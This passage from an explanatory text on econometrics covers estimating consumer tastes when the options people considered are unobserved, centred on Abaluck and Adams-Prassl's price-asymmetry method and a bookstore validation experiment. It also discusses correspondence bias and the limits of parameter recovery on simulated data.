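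The participants made an error of this kind. On average, they were willing to pay 11.67 cents extra for the gift of someone from the cooperative game, when the rational figure was zero. They showed correspondence bias even though they could see the constraint and had money at stake. However, the rational figure is zero only if participants accurately expected how often people cooperate in each game. Someone who expected less defection than there was would undervalue the second group even with perfect reasoning.

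The extra payment was smaller when participants had played both games themselves. When they also saw how each person had acted in both games, it fell to about 2 cents, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They could then compare two people's behavior in the same game, so they no longer had to allow for the incentives. The drop therefore does not show that they had overcome the bias and would reason better about someone they had seen in only one game.

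### Estimating tastes when the options are unknown

Unlike the experimenter with the red and blue tokens, economists often have records of real choices but don't know what people wanted or which options they noticed. Barseghyan and colleagues describe one way around this, which is to assume that one factor affects what people notice but not what they like, and that another does the reverse. Advertising is a common candidate for the first factor, but an advertisement may also make people like the product.

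In *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose*, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) use a different clue, asymmetry in how customers respond to price changes. If people consider every option, a $1 rise in the price of A should send as many customers to B as a $1 rise in the price of B sends to A. Inattention can break this symmetry. For example, people may stay with their current insurance plan without looking at others until its price rises enough to bother them. A rise in their own plan's price then makes some of them look around, but they don't notice a change in a rival's price.

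For this case, the method calculates how attention changes with the price of the current plan:

relative change in attention = (E₁ − E₂) / s

Here s is the rival's market share, E₁ is how much that share rises when the current plan's price rises slightly, and E₂ is how much the current plan's share rises when the rival's price rises by the same amount.

Suppose 40% of customers look at both plans, and half of those choose the rival, giving it a 20% share. A $1 rise in either price makes 5% of the people looking switch to the other plan, which is 2% of all customers. If the current plan's price rises, the share of customers looking also goes from 40% to 44%, and half of the newcomers choose the rival. The rival therefore gains about 4 percentage points instead of 2. The extra 2 points are 10% of the rival's 20% share, which matches the 10% relative increase in the share of customers looking.

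This gives only the change in attention. To find the level of attention, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume either that everyone would look at other plans if their current one became expensive enough, or that attention follows a particular curve. They also assume, among other things, that people care about a dollar equally whichever product they spend it on, and that the unmeasured causes of attention are unrelated to the unmeasured causes of taste. This last assumption resembles the separate random draws in a test bed. Adaptive preferences can violate it, because someone who has stopped wanting what they can't afford may also have stopped looking at it.

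To check the method, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl had 149 Yale students make 50 choices each among goods from the university bookstore. Each screen showed only some of ten goods, at random prices, and more expensive goods were more likely to appear. One choice counted for real. The researchers then estimated the students' tastes from the purchases alone, ignoring which goods each screen had shown.

| Method | Effect of price on taste | Effect of price on being shown |
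|---|---|---|
| Assumes that students saw all ten goods | −0.054 | not estimated |
| Infers what they saw, by maximum likelihood | −0.196 | 0.137 |
| Infers what they saw, by indirect inference | −0.157 | 0.133 |
| Standard of comparison | −0.173 | 0.15 |

A value of −0.173 means that each extra dollar lowers the odds of choosing a good by 16%. The method that ignored the hidden options estimated a drop of 5%. It treated students' purchases of expensive goods as evidence that they hardly minded the price, when those goods had simply appeared more often. Both versions of the new method came much closer.

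Indirect inference adjusts the model until purchases simulated from it show the same pattern of price effects as the real ones. Maximum likelihood instead picks the values that make the observed purchases most probable, which ties the answer less clearly to the asymmetries.

The students' tastes were their own, so the experiment tests the method's assumptions about taste as a pure simulation could not. But the researchers chose what appeared on the screen using the same kind of rule that the method assumes, so the experiment doesn't show that real attention follows that rule. The standard for taste is also an estimate, made with a simple model from the options the students actually saw.

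*Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2019) instead assumes either that people have relatively few possible choice sets or that researchers observe each household for long enough. In the paper's data on breakfast cereal, ignoring hidden choice sets could also bias the estimated preferences.

The distinction between taste and inattention affects policy. More than 90% of people in Medicare's prescription drug program keep their plan from year to year. Moving them to a cheaper plan may help if they stay because they haven't looked at the alternatives, but it may not if they stay because switching is a burden. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl estimate that moving everyone would bring almost no benefit on average, but moving only those who would save at least $300 would bring large benefits.

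### What recovering a known answer proves

Before applying a method to real data, researchers often test it on data they have simulated. They choose parameter values, generate behavior from them and check whether the method recovers those values. This test, called parameter recovery, can reveal programming errors, too little data or quantities that the data can't separate, but it can't show that real people behave like the simulated agents.

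Suppose a host wants to know what share of guests dislike parties. The host assumes that everyone is free to stay and that guests follow the Boltzmann rule with β at 2, so that 88.1% of those who dislike the party leave early and 11.9% of the others do. The share who dislike parties is then

(share leaving early − 0.119) / 0.762

To test this formula, the host simulates many guests, 30% of whom dislike parties. About 34.8% leave early, and the formula correctly estimates that 30% dislike parties. At the real parties, 30% of guests also dislike parties, but half of all guests have a last train to catch, so 67.4% leave early and the formula's estimate rises to 73%.

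More simulations would not have exposed the mistake, because none of the simulated guests had a train to catch. The real data wouldn't expose it either, because the model can produce any share of early departures from 12% to 88%, and the observed share of 67.4% is within that range.

To test a model, researchers need data that could contradict it. With ten products, the fullest version of Abaluck and Adams-Prassl's model has to explain 45 differences between price effects with only ten changes in attention, so the data could contradict it in many ways. In the bookstore experiment, a simpler version of the model passed a test of this kind, and a model in which students considered all ten goods failed. But a false model can also pass, and Abaluck and Adams-Prassl acknowledge that if their background assumptions are wrong, researchers using the method could mistake another source of asymmetry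 for inattention.

The same limit applies to any test bed whose agents follow the choice rule that the tested system assumes. A designer could test the rule itself by paying people for particular goods, as Smith proposed, and varying which of those goods appear on the screen, as Abaluck and Adams-Prassl did. The designer would know the induced goals and the options on display, while the participants would choose in their own way.
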